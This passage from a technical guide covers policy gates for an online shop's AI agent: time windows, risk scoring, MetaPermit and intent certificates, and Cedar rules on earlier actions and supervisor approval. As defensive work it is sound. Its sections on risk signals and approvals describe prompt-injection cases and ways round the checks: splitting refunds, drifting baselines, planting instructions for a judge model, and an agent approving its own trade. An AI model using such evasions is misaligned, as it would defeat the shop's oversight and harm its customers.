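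```

If the window starts on Friday evening, its last two hours fall on Saturday. A rule that requires both "Friday" and the test above is open on Friday from 00:00 to 02:00 and again from 22:00 to midnight. The builder has to require Friday for the evening part and Saturday for the morning part. The weekday in UTC can also differ from the local one, since 00:30 on Monday in Berlin is still Sunday in UTC.

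People make more mistakes writing the end of a window than the start. AWS, Google Cloud and Scaleway, a French cloud provider, have all published examples with errors, and Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* contains another.

| Source | Stated purpose | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | All of January | Before 23:59:59 on 31 January | Refuses calls in the last second |
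| Google Cloud | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | Hour from 9 to 17, inclusive | Stays open until 18:00 |
| Google Cloud | At or after 09:30 | Hour at least 9 and minute at least 30 | Refuses calls at 10:15 |
| Scaleway | 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | Hour greater than 8 and less than 17 | Opens at 09:00 |
| Scaleway | Weekends only | Day is neither Sunday nor Saturday | Allows only weekdays |

The lost second in January will rarely matter, but the extra hour might, because the agent could pay refunds from 17:00 to 18:00, after the staff have gone home. Google Cloud's page warns that an hour of "17" includes every minute up to 17:59 and recommends 16 instead, but its sample rule still uses 17. The error also appears in the attribute reference, which repeats the condition and describes it as 09:00 to 17:00.

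The 09:30 example fails because it tests the hour and the minute separately, so it refuses every request in the first half of every hour. A correct version accepts any hour after 9, or hour 9 with a minute of at least 30.

Including a window's start and excluding its end avoids most of these mistakes. The end of January is then "before 1 February, 00:00", and AWS writes the end of February the same way in another example. Adjacent windows meet without a gap or an overlap, and a window's length is its end minus its start. The `between()` function in Google Cloud's *Configuring time and day access conditions* follows this convention. But the page still has two inconsistent versions of a rule for a 9-to-5 shift, one running from 09:00 to 17:59 and the other starting at 09:30.

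Automatic checks can catch some of these mistakes. AWS has a validation mode that checks a new rule together with all the others and rejects it if the result is too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. This may expose a condition that is never true. But no validator can detect that someone who wrote "15:00 UTC" meant 5 p.m. in Berlin in December, which is 16:00 UTC.

### Whose clock counts

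The clocks of the agent, the gate, the policy engine and the payment service may disagree. AWS's gateway uses the time at which the policy engine evaluates the call. A builder who runs Cedar directly has to supply the time, and should take it from the gate's own server. If the rule used an argument such as `requested_at`, a model could enter "10:15" at night. AWS puts the tool's arguments under `context.input` and the clock separately under `context.system`.

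If the gate's clock is three minutes slow, refunds stay open until 17:03. If there are several gate servers and their clocks differ, one might refuse the agent's request and another might allow it on a retry. The shop should synchronize all the clocks with a network time service and raise an alarm when one drifts.

An action happens slightly after the gate allows it. A refund allowed at 16:59:59 may reach the payment provider's books at 17:00:01. Anyone who compares the gate's log with the provider's should match entries by order number to avoid reporting false violations. Services that the agent can reach without the gate may rely on the expiry time in its token, which can be well after the window closes.

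### Jobs that outlast the window

Adding a column to a large table can take a while, and the gate checks only the start. If a change may take 30 minutes and the window closes at 04:00, the last safe start is 03:30. For a window that closes at time c and a job that takes at most d:

last start = c − d

The shop therefore replaces 04:00 with 03:30 in its permit rule for adding columns. It should base d on the longest run it expects, ideally after a rehearsal on a copy of the database, and update d as the tables grow. A quick operation can have its own rule with a later end time.

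Tools for scheduled maintenance have a separate cutoff setting for new tasks. In an example from AWS's *Maintenance window scheduling and active period options*, a window opens at 15:55 UTC and lasts five hours, with a cutoff two hours before the end. No new task may start after 18:55, and tasks already running have until 20:55 to finish.

According to an older post on the AWS operations blog, the service never stopped a running task, even after the window had closed. Since October 2021, operators have been able to choose whether running tasks stop or continue at the cutoff (AWS, 2021).

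The shop's gate has no such choice, because it has no control over a call after forwarding it. The database can stop the job if the shop sets a 30-minute time limit on the MCP server's database account. But stopping a structural change halfway can be worse than letting it run over, because the database may take a long time to undo the work or may leave part of it in place. The shop should find out which of these its database does before setting the limit.

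Work that takes several calls can also be left half done when the window closes. Suppose the agent adds a column to the orders table at 03:25, but the gate refuses its call to fill the column at 03:40. The column then stays empty for a week. The shop can avoid this by offering the whole migration as a single tool, or by giving the tool that fills columns a later cutoff than the tool that creates them.

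### Which products can test the clock

AWS supports every rule shown above if the builder converts the hours to UTC. The feature appears to be recent, because another AWS guide still lists date and time comparisons as unsupported. The names in the documentation are easy to confuse. "Time-based" conditions use the clock, whereas AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules about earlier events in a session.

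**Google Cloud** has better functions for time, but it is unclear whether they work for agents that go through its Agent Gateway. For ordinary cloud permissions, `request.time` is available for all services, and its functions accept named time zones. The shop's office hours take four comparisons, which don't need editing when daylight saving time starts or ends. The day of the week in Berlin must be at least 1 (Monday) and at most 5 (Friday), and the hour must be at least 9 and less than 17. The last comparison is `request.time.getHours("Europe/Berlin") < 17`.

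Google's attribute reference lists these conditions only for allow policies, so a freeze written as a timed deny rule is not a documented use.

Agent Gateway has its own newer rules, called access policies. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* lists attributes for the destination, the tool and its labels, but none for the time. The gateway also accepts the older allow and deny policies, and Google Cloud's attribute table for those has none for the time either.

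Some evidence suggests that the older allow policies accept a time limit anyway. Pulumi's *gcp.iap.AgentRegistryMcpServerIamPolicy* (2026), reference documentation for a tool that configures cloud services from code, shows how to give a caller access to a registered MCP server. One example adds the condition `request.time < timestamp("2020-01-01T00:00:00Z")`, which matches Google's statement that `request.time` works for all services. But the example grants access to a human user and expires at the end of 2019, years before Agent Gateway existed, so it looks like a template that nobody adapted or tried out. The page also warns that such conditions have known limitations.

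The shop can check whether the gateway enforces the time limit by making two calls on a test system. It first gives the agent access with an expired time limit, and the gateway should refuse the call. It then moves the limit to the next day, and the same call should succeed. If another policy also grants the agent access during the test, the first call will succeed despite the expired limit. Even if both results are right, the shop would be relying on the older type of policy, and Google Cloud recommends that customers create only access policies.

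Support is firmer for Google's own MCP servers, such as the one for its BigQuery database service. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google details IAM conditions to tighten cloud access* that in July 2026 Google published guidance on conditions for the role that lets a caller use these servers. One condition limits the caller to named tools. Another example in the guidance limits a role to weekdays from 9 to 5 in Berlin. A builder could presumably join the two with "and", though Tarre's account doesn't show them together.

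If the shop's access policies can't check the time, it could have a scheduled program add and remove rules. This is acceptable for a freeze, because if the program fails to remove the ban, the agent just stays blocked. It is riskier for refund hours, because one failed run at 17:00 would leave refunds open all night, so the shop would do better to check those hours in the MCP server.

**Pomerium** has criteria for the date, the day of the week and the time of day, and another for the name of an MCP tool. Its deny rules override its allow rules. The time criteria come only with Pomerium Zero and the Enterprise Console, according to Pomerium's documentation. These rules close refunds outside office hours and leave other tools alone:

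```yaml
- deny:
    and:
      - mcp_tool: issue_refund
      - day_of_week: sat-sun
- deny:
    and:
      - mcp_tool: issue_refund
      - time_of_day:
          timezone: Europe/Berlin
          before: "09:00"
- deny:
    and:
      - mcp_tool: issue_refund
      - time_of_day:
          timezone: Europe/Berlin
          after: "17:00"
```

Pomerium requires a time zone for the time of day and recommends city names, because abbreviations such as EST change during the year. The documentation shows no time zone for the day of the week, so the shop should test a call shortly after midnight in Berlin, when it is still the previous day in UTC.

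| Product | Clock in rules for agents | Named time zones | Weekdays | Freeze as a timed deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's agent gateway | Yes | No, UTC only | As lists of dates | Yes |
| Google's Agent Gateway, access policies | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Google's Agent Gateway, older allow policies | Probably; needs a test | Probably | Probably | Not documented |
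| Pomerium Zero and Enterprise | Yes | Yes, for the time of day | Yes | Yes |

AWS's gateway can check both the amount and the hours in the shop's refund rule, but someone has to renew its list of dates. Pomerium's rules need no renewal, but none of its listed criteria covers a tool's arguments, so the MCP server or the payment service would have to enforce the 500-euro limit.

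## Writing a risk condition

The shop's agent may issue refunds and change the database only when risk "is not high", but the shop hasn't yet decided what determines the risk level. The proxy checks a time window by comparing the clock with written hours, but for a risk condition it has to compare an estimate of the risk with a limit, and both the estimate and the limit can be wrong.

The estimate can draw on three sources:

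| Source | Question | Warning sign in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The call itself | How much harm could this call do? | A large refund, or one to a new bank account |
| The caller's state | Does the agent look compromised? | The agent requests access to the payroll service for the first time |
| The fit with the task | Does the call serve what the user asked for? | Lena asks for a list of late parcels, and the agent calls the refund tool |

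Each source misses cases that another can catch. If a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent refund a stranger's order, the amount may be ordinary and the agent may be working at its usual pace, so only a comparison with Lena's request would expose the call. If a thief uses the agent's token at night, there may be no request to compare, but the burst of activity may stand out.

### Risk as an expected loss

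Access rules based on estimated risk are older than AI agents. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, described a system that IBM developed with the US Department of Defense. Intelligence agencies had found that fixed rules didn't fit events nobody had foreseen. They either withheld information from people who needed it or gave them almost unlimited access. Risk-adaptable access control, the general name for the alternative, ties the decision to the expected damage:

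risk = probability of damage × value of damage

The system allows access when the risk is below a soft boundary and refuses it when the risk is above a hard boundary. Between the two, it allows access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a deduction from the user's "risk credit". The deduction is the risk minus the soft boundary.

Suppose one in 100 of the shop's refunds is wrong, and the shop sets its boundaries at 2 and 50 euros. A 450-euro refund then has a risk of 4.50 euros, so the gate allows it and deducts the 2.50 euros above the lower boundary from the agent's daily credit. With a credit of 100 euros a day, the agent can make 40 such refunds. The credit therefore caps the total, which the limit of 500 euros per refund did not do. If removing a table has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing 200,000 euros of damage, its risk is 200 euros, which is above the upper boundary, so the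 gate refuses it.

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to reward employees who used their credit well. An agent has no pay to gain or lose, so the shop can adopt the cap but not the incentive. Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access decision is a guess about the future. Writing the guess down lets the shop replace "one in 100" with the real error rate once it has data.

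### Scoring the text of a call

A plain rule can test the tool, the amount and the destination, but free text needs a classifier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that gateway rules can use scores from its content checks. The announcement lists five regions for the feature, including London and Stockholm but not Frankfurt.

Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested the feature. Each check returns a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the rule compares it with a threshold. The defaults are 0.2 for harmful content, 0.4 for attacks on the model and 0.2 for sensitive information. Adapted to the shop, a rule would look like this:

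```text
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::PromptAttack(["PROMPT_INJECTION"],
    [context.input.reason])["PROMPT_INJECTION"]
    .confidenceScore
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.4"))
};
```

The shop should validate the condition before relying on it, because Jinno used this form for violent content and found that the sensitive-information check rejects that form.

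A hostile instruction usually reaches the agent in a tool's result, where a check on arguments won't find it. AWS's `suppressOutput` rules check the result of a permitted call and can withhold it. Jinno used one to withhold responses containing email addresses. These rules work only on complete responses, so they block everything from an agent that streams its answer.

The same message can also get different scores. In one test, the gateway blocked a threatening Japanese sentence in three of four attempts, probably because its score was close to the threshold. Four attempts are too few to estimate the true rate reliably, but an attacker whose message is blocked can send it again.

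### Microsoft's risk detections for agents

Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's service for spotting compromised accounts, rates the agent's state. Microsoft determines a baseline of the agent's normal activity in Entra ID and looks for departures from it. As of May 2026, six detections could flag an agent:

| Detection | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach services it doesn't usually use |
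| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach a service it has no permission for, and fails |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whose account looks compromised |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft |

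Each detection contributes to a risk level of low, medium or high, but Microsoft's table doesn't list which level each one produces. The clearest case is an administrator's confirmation, which sets the level to high and gives the shop a simple way to test its policy on a spare agent.

The blocking policy covers all agent identities and all services, with the "agent risk" condition set to high. For agents' own user accounts, Microsoft also blocks at medium risk.

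The documentation has changed since May. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits, shows that agent detections left preview in June. Microsoft also described a "Learning Mode", which suppresses behavioural alerts for agents that have too little history because they are new or have been inactive. During this period, a separate detection checks for clearly malicious behaviour.

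The same edit attributes risky activity to the user when an agent acts on that user's behalf. If an attacker misuses the agent through Lena's session, her risk level should rise rather than the agent's. Her colleagues can then keep using the agent, but the policy for high-risk agents won't stop the attack, so the shop also needs a policy on user risk.

### When the signal arrives late

All six detections were offline in May, meaning that Microsoft computed them after the event. It is unclear whether that has changed. *Conditional Access*, a later list of documentation edits, records that the page on agent policies now refers to "real-time risk information" instead of session risk information. This describes what a policy reads when it makes a decision, but doesn't establish that the detections run in real time. AdminDroid, a vendor of Microsoft 365 tools, also advertises "real-time blocking",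 but a policy can act immediately on a risk level that is already out of date.

For an agent that makes r calls a minute, with a detection delay of D minutes and a further wait of w minutes until something enforces the new level:

calls before the block = r × (D + w)

Microsoft gives no typical detection delay for agents, so this example assumes 30 minutes. At 20 calls a minute, the agent makes 600 calls before its risk level changes. If they are all refunds of 450 euros, the shop has paid out 270,000 euros. If only the token issuer enforces the risk level, a 60-minute token can allow up to 1,200 more calls before it expires. The gate can block the agent sooner by fetching the list of risky agents through Microsoft's API every minute, but it can't shorten the detection delay.

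The detections also rely on activity in Entra ID, such as sign-ins and requests for access. An agent with a valid token can send hundreds of refunds through its usual payment server without signing in again, so there may be no spike in that activity. The shop can use Microsoft's rating to catch a compromise that lasts for hours. To catch faster problems, the gate needs its own signals, such as the number of refunds in the past ten minutes, which it can check with a history condition.

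### MetaPermit: a model describes the call, rules decide

Checking whether a call fits the task means interpreting language, which a plain rule can't do. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a model describe each call in a fixed vocabulary and leave the decision to rules. The model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and the results of earlier tool calls. It then fills in five attributes:

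| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no |
| How clear is the request? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is the action? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the request? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | Aligned, misaligned |

The policy engine applies the first rule that matches:

1. Deny if the user doesn't want an action.
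2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is only supporting.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

Suppose Lena asks the agent to refund order 81734, but an email contains a hidden instruction to refund order 90210. The refund tool serves her request directly, so rule 3 doesn't apply. Order 90210 doesn't match her request, so rule 4 denies that call. Rule 8 allows the refund she asked for.

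Ma and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. They also used AgentDyn, an extension in which third-party instructions can be a legitimate part of the work. The table combines their results for each group of tasks, weighted by the number of cases.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With MetaPermit | Tasks completed, no defence | With MetaPermit |
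|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 0% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | 35.0% | 0% | 58.5% | 14.5% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.5% | 0% | 47.2% | 27.6% |

The 0.1% is six cases in which the model mentioned the attack in its reasoning but made no harmful call. On AgentDojo, MetaPermit stopped the attacks with little loss of useful work, and with Qwen3 it raised the completion rate because attacks no longer diverted the agent from its task. On AgentDyn, it prevented most of the useful work with Qwen3 and over a third with MiniMax.

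The shop's work is more like AgentDyn. When Lena asks the agent to work through the morning's complaints, every order number comes from an email. MetaPermit prompts the model to treat a value that appears only in outside content as misaligned unless the request needs it. The model will block honest refunds if it applies this rule strictly, and allow the stranger's refund if it applies it loosely. At night the agent has no user request, so the shop would have to write a standing description of the job for the model to use instead.

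To test the gate separately from the agent, the researchers took 95 malicious calls and added text that revealed the rules and told the model which values to return. The gate blocked all of them. The text changed the risk attribute from a blocking value to a permissive one in 16.8% of cases, but the attributes for the tool and the arguments still blocked those calls. Even with no failures in 95 trials, the true failure rate for this kind of attack could still be about 3%. The strength of the model also matters, since 5.8% of attacks in the banking tasks succeeded despite MetaPermit with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

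### What the fixed rules add

MetaPermit still depends on a model's judgement, so the researchers compared it with a guard in which the same model simply permits or denies the call. The test used a sample from both benchmarks.

| Model | Design | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MetaPermit | 0.20% | 45.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Direct verdict | 0.61% | 42.0% |
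| Qwen3-235B | MetaPermit | 0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Direct verdict | 0.25% | 12.8% |

For each model, the difference in attack success is probably only one or two cases. The gap in completed tasks is large for Qwen3, but the rules may not explain all of it. Ma and colleagues state that the two designs differ only in output format, but the prompts they print differ much more than that. MetaPermit's prompt has long instructions on which inputs to distrust and how to judge the arguments, while the guard's prompt is a few lines long.

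The researchers ran 50 queries 20 times each. MetaPermit's decision stayed the same in all 20 runs for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the direct verdict. The full set of attributes stayed the same for only 6%, so the rules absorbed some of the variation in the model's answers. But MetaPermit still changed its decision at least once for most queries, so an auditor can trace each decision to a rule but can't count on getting the same decision next time.

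### Deriving limits from the request

MetaPermit's model reads tool results, which may contain an attack. The gateway in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) keeps that text out of the decision about what the user wants. It turns the user's own message into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted actions, targets and amounts. The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks each call against the certificate. Emails, attachments and tool results can't add anything to the certificate.

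If Lena writes "refund 450 euros for order 81734", the certificate permits one refund, for that order, up to that amount. A refund of 4,500 euros fails, as does one for another order. The certificate can only narrow what the shop's fixed rules allow:

permissions for this request ⊆ permissions under the fixed rules

This holds even if the model that writes the certificate makes a mistake. If the certificate is too broad, the agent can exceed Lena's request, but it can't exceed the shop's limits on amount and hours.

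When a task's targets aren't known in advance, Zhu and Wang split the task between two certificates. The first lets the agent find duplicate records and show them to the user. The second lets it delete a record only after the user has picked it. Lena could approve the morning's refunds this way, but she would have to read the list.

Zhu and Wang evaluated the gateway on their own synthetic tasks, so the figures aren't comparable with the AgentDojo results. In 306 trials with real models, the gateway completed no unsafe action. It accepted more authority than the request justified at rates of 9% to 27%, but always as a draft awaiting review. An extra correction step removed these drafts but also prevented a substantial share of the useful work. The design's safety therefore depends partly on the reviewers, and one of the threats Zhu and Wang list is an attacker who floods reviewers with plausible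 drafts.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that a language model used as a judge has the same weakness it is supposed to guard against. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises builders to treat the model as an untrusted actor because it is unpredictable and doesn't reliably separate commands from data. One malicious text might fool both the agent and its judge. A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same input, and engineers can test it at its exact limits.

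A harmful call can look exactly like a legitimate one. Ma and colleagues describe a user who asks for $1,500 to go back to Bob and an attacker who leaves a note asking for $1,500 to go to Eve. The tool and the amount are the same, so a fixed rule would need a list of correct recipients for every request. *Guardrails*, documentation from the vendor Speakeasy, recommends using a model to judge risks that depend on context, such as a data leak through `curl` (a program for sending web requests), a refund without prior authorization or a deletion on a live system.

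Two of those three examples don't need a judge. The gate can check for a recorded approval before a refund, and the shop can keep credentials for the live system away from the agent. The leak is harder to prevent, because a rule can restrict where data goes but can't recognise a customer's address in arbitrary text.

If good and bad calls differ in something the gate can read, a fixed rule is cheaper and more reliable than a model. If they differ only in meaning, a model is the only automatic check available, and it should be able to remove access but never grant it. That way, if the model fails, the shop still has its fixed limits.

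### Most alarms are false

Suppose the shop grows until its agents make 50,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 49,990 | 499.9 |
| Total | 50,000 | 509.4 |

Only 9.5 of about 509 alarms, or 1.9%, are right. The share is this low even with a decent detector because harmless calls are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02%.

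What the shop should do with an alarm depends on the cost of being wrong.

**Asking a person** to review every alarm takes about 17 hours a day, at two minutes per alarm. A reviewer who sees more than 50 false alarms for each real one will probably start approving everything. Human review suits rare and dangerous calls, such as removing a column.

**Denying the call** can make sense even when most alarms are false. If p is the chance that a flagged call is harmful, D the damage it would do and C the cost of blocking a harmless call, denial pays when:

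p × D > (1 − p) × C

Denying a 450-euro refund with p at 1.9% is reasonable as long as wrongly blocking it costs the shop less than about 8.50 euros, as when a staff member can issue the refund by hand in five minutes. Denying a read usually isn't reasonable, because the damage from allowing it is small.

**Narrowing the agent to read-only** affects every later call, so it needs stronger evidence. At 509 alarms a day, one arrives about every three minutes. If each alarm put a single agent into read-only mode for 15 minutes, that agent could hardly ever issue a refund. Repeated alarms or a high rating from Microsoft are better triggers. Read-only mode also doesn't stop leaks if the agent can still send data out through a web request.

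**Blocking the agent completely** suits a confirmed compromise. It is the only response Entra ID offers for an agent acting under its own identity, so the proxy has to apply any milder one.

The shop can also make a larger share of the alarms correct by running the same detector only on calls that can do damage. If the 50,000 calls include 2,000 refunds, and all 10 harmful calls are refunds, the detector raises about 29 alarms, of which 32% are correct. One person can review those in an hour.

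### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The vendor's default is only a starting point. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of an attack.

Jinno recommends recording scores without blocking anything, then counting misses and false alarms at several thresholds. AWS can run a single rule this way while still enforcing the others. Ordinary traffic is enough to measure false alarms because nearly every call is harmless. It contains too few attacks to measure misses, so the shop has to add some, including attacks in the languages its customers use.

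The shop can set the threshold based on how many alarms its staff can handle. If they can review 30 refunds a day, the shop sorts a typical day's refunds by score and puts the threshold just below the 30th-highest score. It then runs its test attacks and checks how many score below the threshold. If too many do, it needs more reviewers or a better detector, because lowering the threshold to catch them would flag more refunds than the staff can review.

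Two thresholds work better than one for a risk level that changes over time. If an agent becomes high-risk at 0.7 and returns to normal only below 0.5, a score wavering around 0.7 won't repeatedly switch the agent's permissions on and off.

### When the signal is missing

An agent with no risk level may still be risky, because the scoring service may be down or the agent may be too new to have a baseline. Under Learning Mode, a new agent can appear clean because Microsoft is suppressing its behavioural alerts.

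Cedar makes this easy to get wrong. If the shop writes `forbid ... when { context.risk_level == "high" }` and the level is missing, the comparison causes an error. Cedar ignores the rule, and the call goes through. A builder who runs Cedar directly can write the ban the other way round:

```text
forbid(principal, action, resource)
unless {
  action == Action::"read_order" ||
  (context has risk_level &&
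   ["none", "low", "medium"].contains(context.risk_level))
};
```

This condition blocks everything except reading unless the gate has supplied one of the three accepted levels. A missing value blocks the call, as does an unexpected one such as "HIGH" or "unknown". The gate should also omit the level if it was last updated more than, say, ten minutes ago, because a cached "low" would otherwise stay in effect after the service that produced it stops running.

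AWS's content checks behave differently from ordinary Cedar rules. When Jinno combined two services in one rule, the gateway couldn't find the text to check for one of them and refused all requests to that service, including harmless ones. MetaPermit also denies a call when it can't parse the model's answer. Refusing is the safer default, but it means a failure in the scoring service can stop the agent's work.

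### Signals the agent can influence

An attacker who controls the agent's text or behaviour can also move some of the signals meant to expose it.

| Signal | Who sets it | How an attacker could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of a refund | The agent, but the payment service pays the same number | Split one large refund into several small ones |
| Stated reason for a refund | The agent | Write whatever sounds harmless |
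| Departure from the baseline | The agent's past behaviour | Increase activity slowly, so that the baseline follows |
| Model's rating of the call | A model that may read hostile text | Include instructions to the model |
| Administrator's confirmation | A person | Deceive the person |

The gate can raise the risk level if the stated reason looks like an attack, but it should not lower the level because the reason looks harmless. The shop has to add up the refunds for each order and each day to catch split refunds.

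An attacker may also want to raise the risk level. Anyone who can email the shop can fill a message with phrases that look like an attack, and anyone who can steer the agent can make it request services it has no permission for. If either is enough to put the agent into read-only mode, a stranger can stop all its refunds with one message. An alarm about an email should therefore hold that email and any refund connected with it. The agent's risk level should rise only when alarms come from several unrelated messages or from its own unusual behaviour.

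## Conditions on earlier actions and on human approval

The shop lets its agent read orders at any time because the agent has no tool for sending data out. Suppose the shop now adds an email tool so that the agent can answer customers. Reading an order is harmless in itself, and an email sent by a low-risk agent at 11:00 on a Tuesday looks like ordinary work. But if the agent reads 200 orders and then emails a stranger, the email may contain 200 home addresses. The gate can only stop that email if it has a record of what the agent read.

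AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives other cases in which every call would pass if checked on its own. In one, an agent looks up a customer, then invents a different account number and sends money there. In another, an agent makes dozens of trades in a loop, and no check adds them up.

Bobby DeSimone, the founder of Pomerium, makes a similar argument in RedMonk's *Access Control for Agentic Software Development with Bobby DeSimone* (2026). He wants the industry to develop "temporal access control", which would evaluate an agent's recent history and behaviour. Pomerium makes an access proxy, so this is a vendor's view, but the email example supports it.

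### What a gate can enforce by watching

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Write ok(s) for "the sequence of steps s is acceptable". The policy must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
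2. Nothing that happens later can repair a bad beginning: if ok(s) is false, ok(s followed by t) is false for every t.
3. Every bad run is already bad after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind are called safety properties. They say that some "bad thing" never happens. Rules about earlier actions belong to this class, as Basin et al. (2012) note in their summary of the result. Schneider's own example forbids sending a message after reading a file, and the monitor needs only two states to enforce it:

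| State | Agent reads an order | Agent sends an email |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing read yet | Allow, and switch to "order read" | Allow |
| Order read | Allow | Refuse |

The gate can't enforce some other reasonable policies. "Every approved refund gets paid" fails the third condition, because the agent could always pay later. The gate can block other actions in the meantime, but it can't make the payment happen. "Every customer gets an answer within ten minutes" is a safety property, but the gate can't enforce it either, because it can't keep the ten minutes from passing.

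The rule "No email reveals customer data" fails the first condition. Whether an email reveals a record depends on whether the text would have been different if the record had been different, and the gate can't determine this from the one run it observes. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after the agent reads an order, but this also blocks harmless replies.

Schneider also warns that a rule against sending covers only the ways of sending that its author has identified. If the payment provider shows the "reason for refund" to the recipient, the agent can send an address in that field, so the shop's rule has to cover the refund tool too.

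### How Dogwood reads the history

Cedar evaluates each request without memory of earlier ones. Dogwood, which AWS open-sourced in August 2026, adds conditions on earlier events and accepts every valid Cedar rule. Dogwood's operators build on metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened and when, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same logic for agents, for rules such as "an irreversible action on an object requires a prior approval for that object".

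AWS's gateway records up to three events for each call, as AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains:

| Event | When the gateway records it | What a rule can test |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | It authorizes the call | Arguments |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | Arguments and result |
| `error` | A rule denies the call, or the tool fails | Arguments |

The email rule then looks like this:

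```text
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"OrderDb___read_order"::request{
      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

The rule matches `request` because the gateway records a response shortly after the call completes. If the rule matched `response`, an agent could evade it by sending its email before the gateway recorded the response.

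This version blocks almost every useful reply, since the agent normally reads an order before it answers the customer. The shop can replace it with a permit rule that allows an email only if an earlier `read_order` response returned the recipient's address. This rule blocks emails to strangers, but if the agent has read two customers' orders, it can still send one customer's data to the other.

Whether that can happen depends on the session, because a rule searches only events from the current request's session. A session consists of an ID, which the caller sends in a header, and the end user's identity. The builder decides when each session begins and ends. If the shop starts a new session for each complaint, the agent can write only to customers whose orders it read for that complaint. But a new session has no history, even if the agent's notes still contain yesterday's orders.

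### An approval at 10:05

So far, staff have issued all refunds above 500 euros by hand. Suppose the shop now lets the agent issue refunds of up to 2,000 euros if a supervisor approves each one. The agent calls a new tool, `request_approval`, with the order number and the amount. The tool shows both to the supervisor and returns her answer. The permit rule follows the pattern of AWS's example for selling shares:

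```text
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Approvals___request_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.order: context.input.order,
      input.amount_eur: context.input.amount_eur,
      output.approved: true
    }
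}
when { context.input.amount_eur <= 2000 };
```

The real rule also needs the office hours, because a permit rule doesn't inherit conditions from another one.

In the braces, the fields on the left belong to the earlier event, and those starting with `context` belong to the refund the agent is requesting now. At 10:00 the agent asks for approval to refund 620 euros for order 81734. The supervisor agrees at 10:05, and the gateway records the response. For each later refund call, the policy engine looks for a response from the past hour that has the same order and amount as the call and has `approved` set to true.

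| Refund call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 620 euros, order 81734, at 11:04 | Allow | The approval is 59 minutes old |
| 620 euros, order 81734, at 11:06 | Deny | The approval is 61 minutes old |
| 640 euros, order 81734, at 10:20 | Deny | Different amount |
| 620 euros, order 90210, at 10:20 | Deny | Different order |

The hour starts when the supervisor answers, so the five minutes she took don't count toward it. The agent also needs permission to call `request_approval`. Otherwise the gateway records an error instead of a response, and the refund rule never matches.

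The rule has to test the tool's output, because the agent writes the input. In AWS's walkthrough for a private bank, the rule for large trades mistakenly looks for an `approve_trade` call with the *input* "approved", so an agent that may call this tool can approve its own trade. The supervisor can't call the approval tool through the gateway under her own login, because her identity would put the event in a different session, where the refund rule doesn't search. With `request_approval`, the agent makes the call in its own session, and the supervisor answers outside it.

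AWS also limits the window for each condition to 24 hours, which restricts when an engineer can give the approval needed to remove a column. For a removal at 02:30 UTC on Sunday, the engineer has to approve it after 02:30 on Saturday, so Friday afternoon is too early.

### One approval, two refunds

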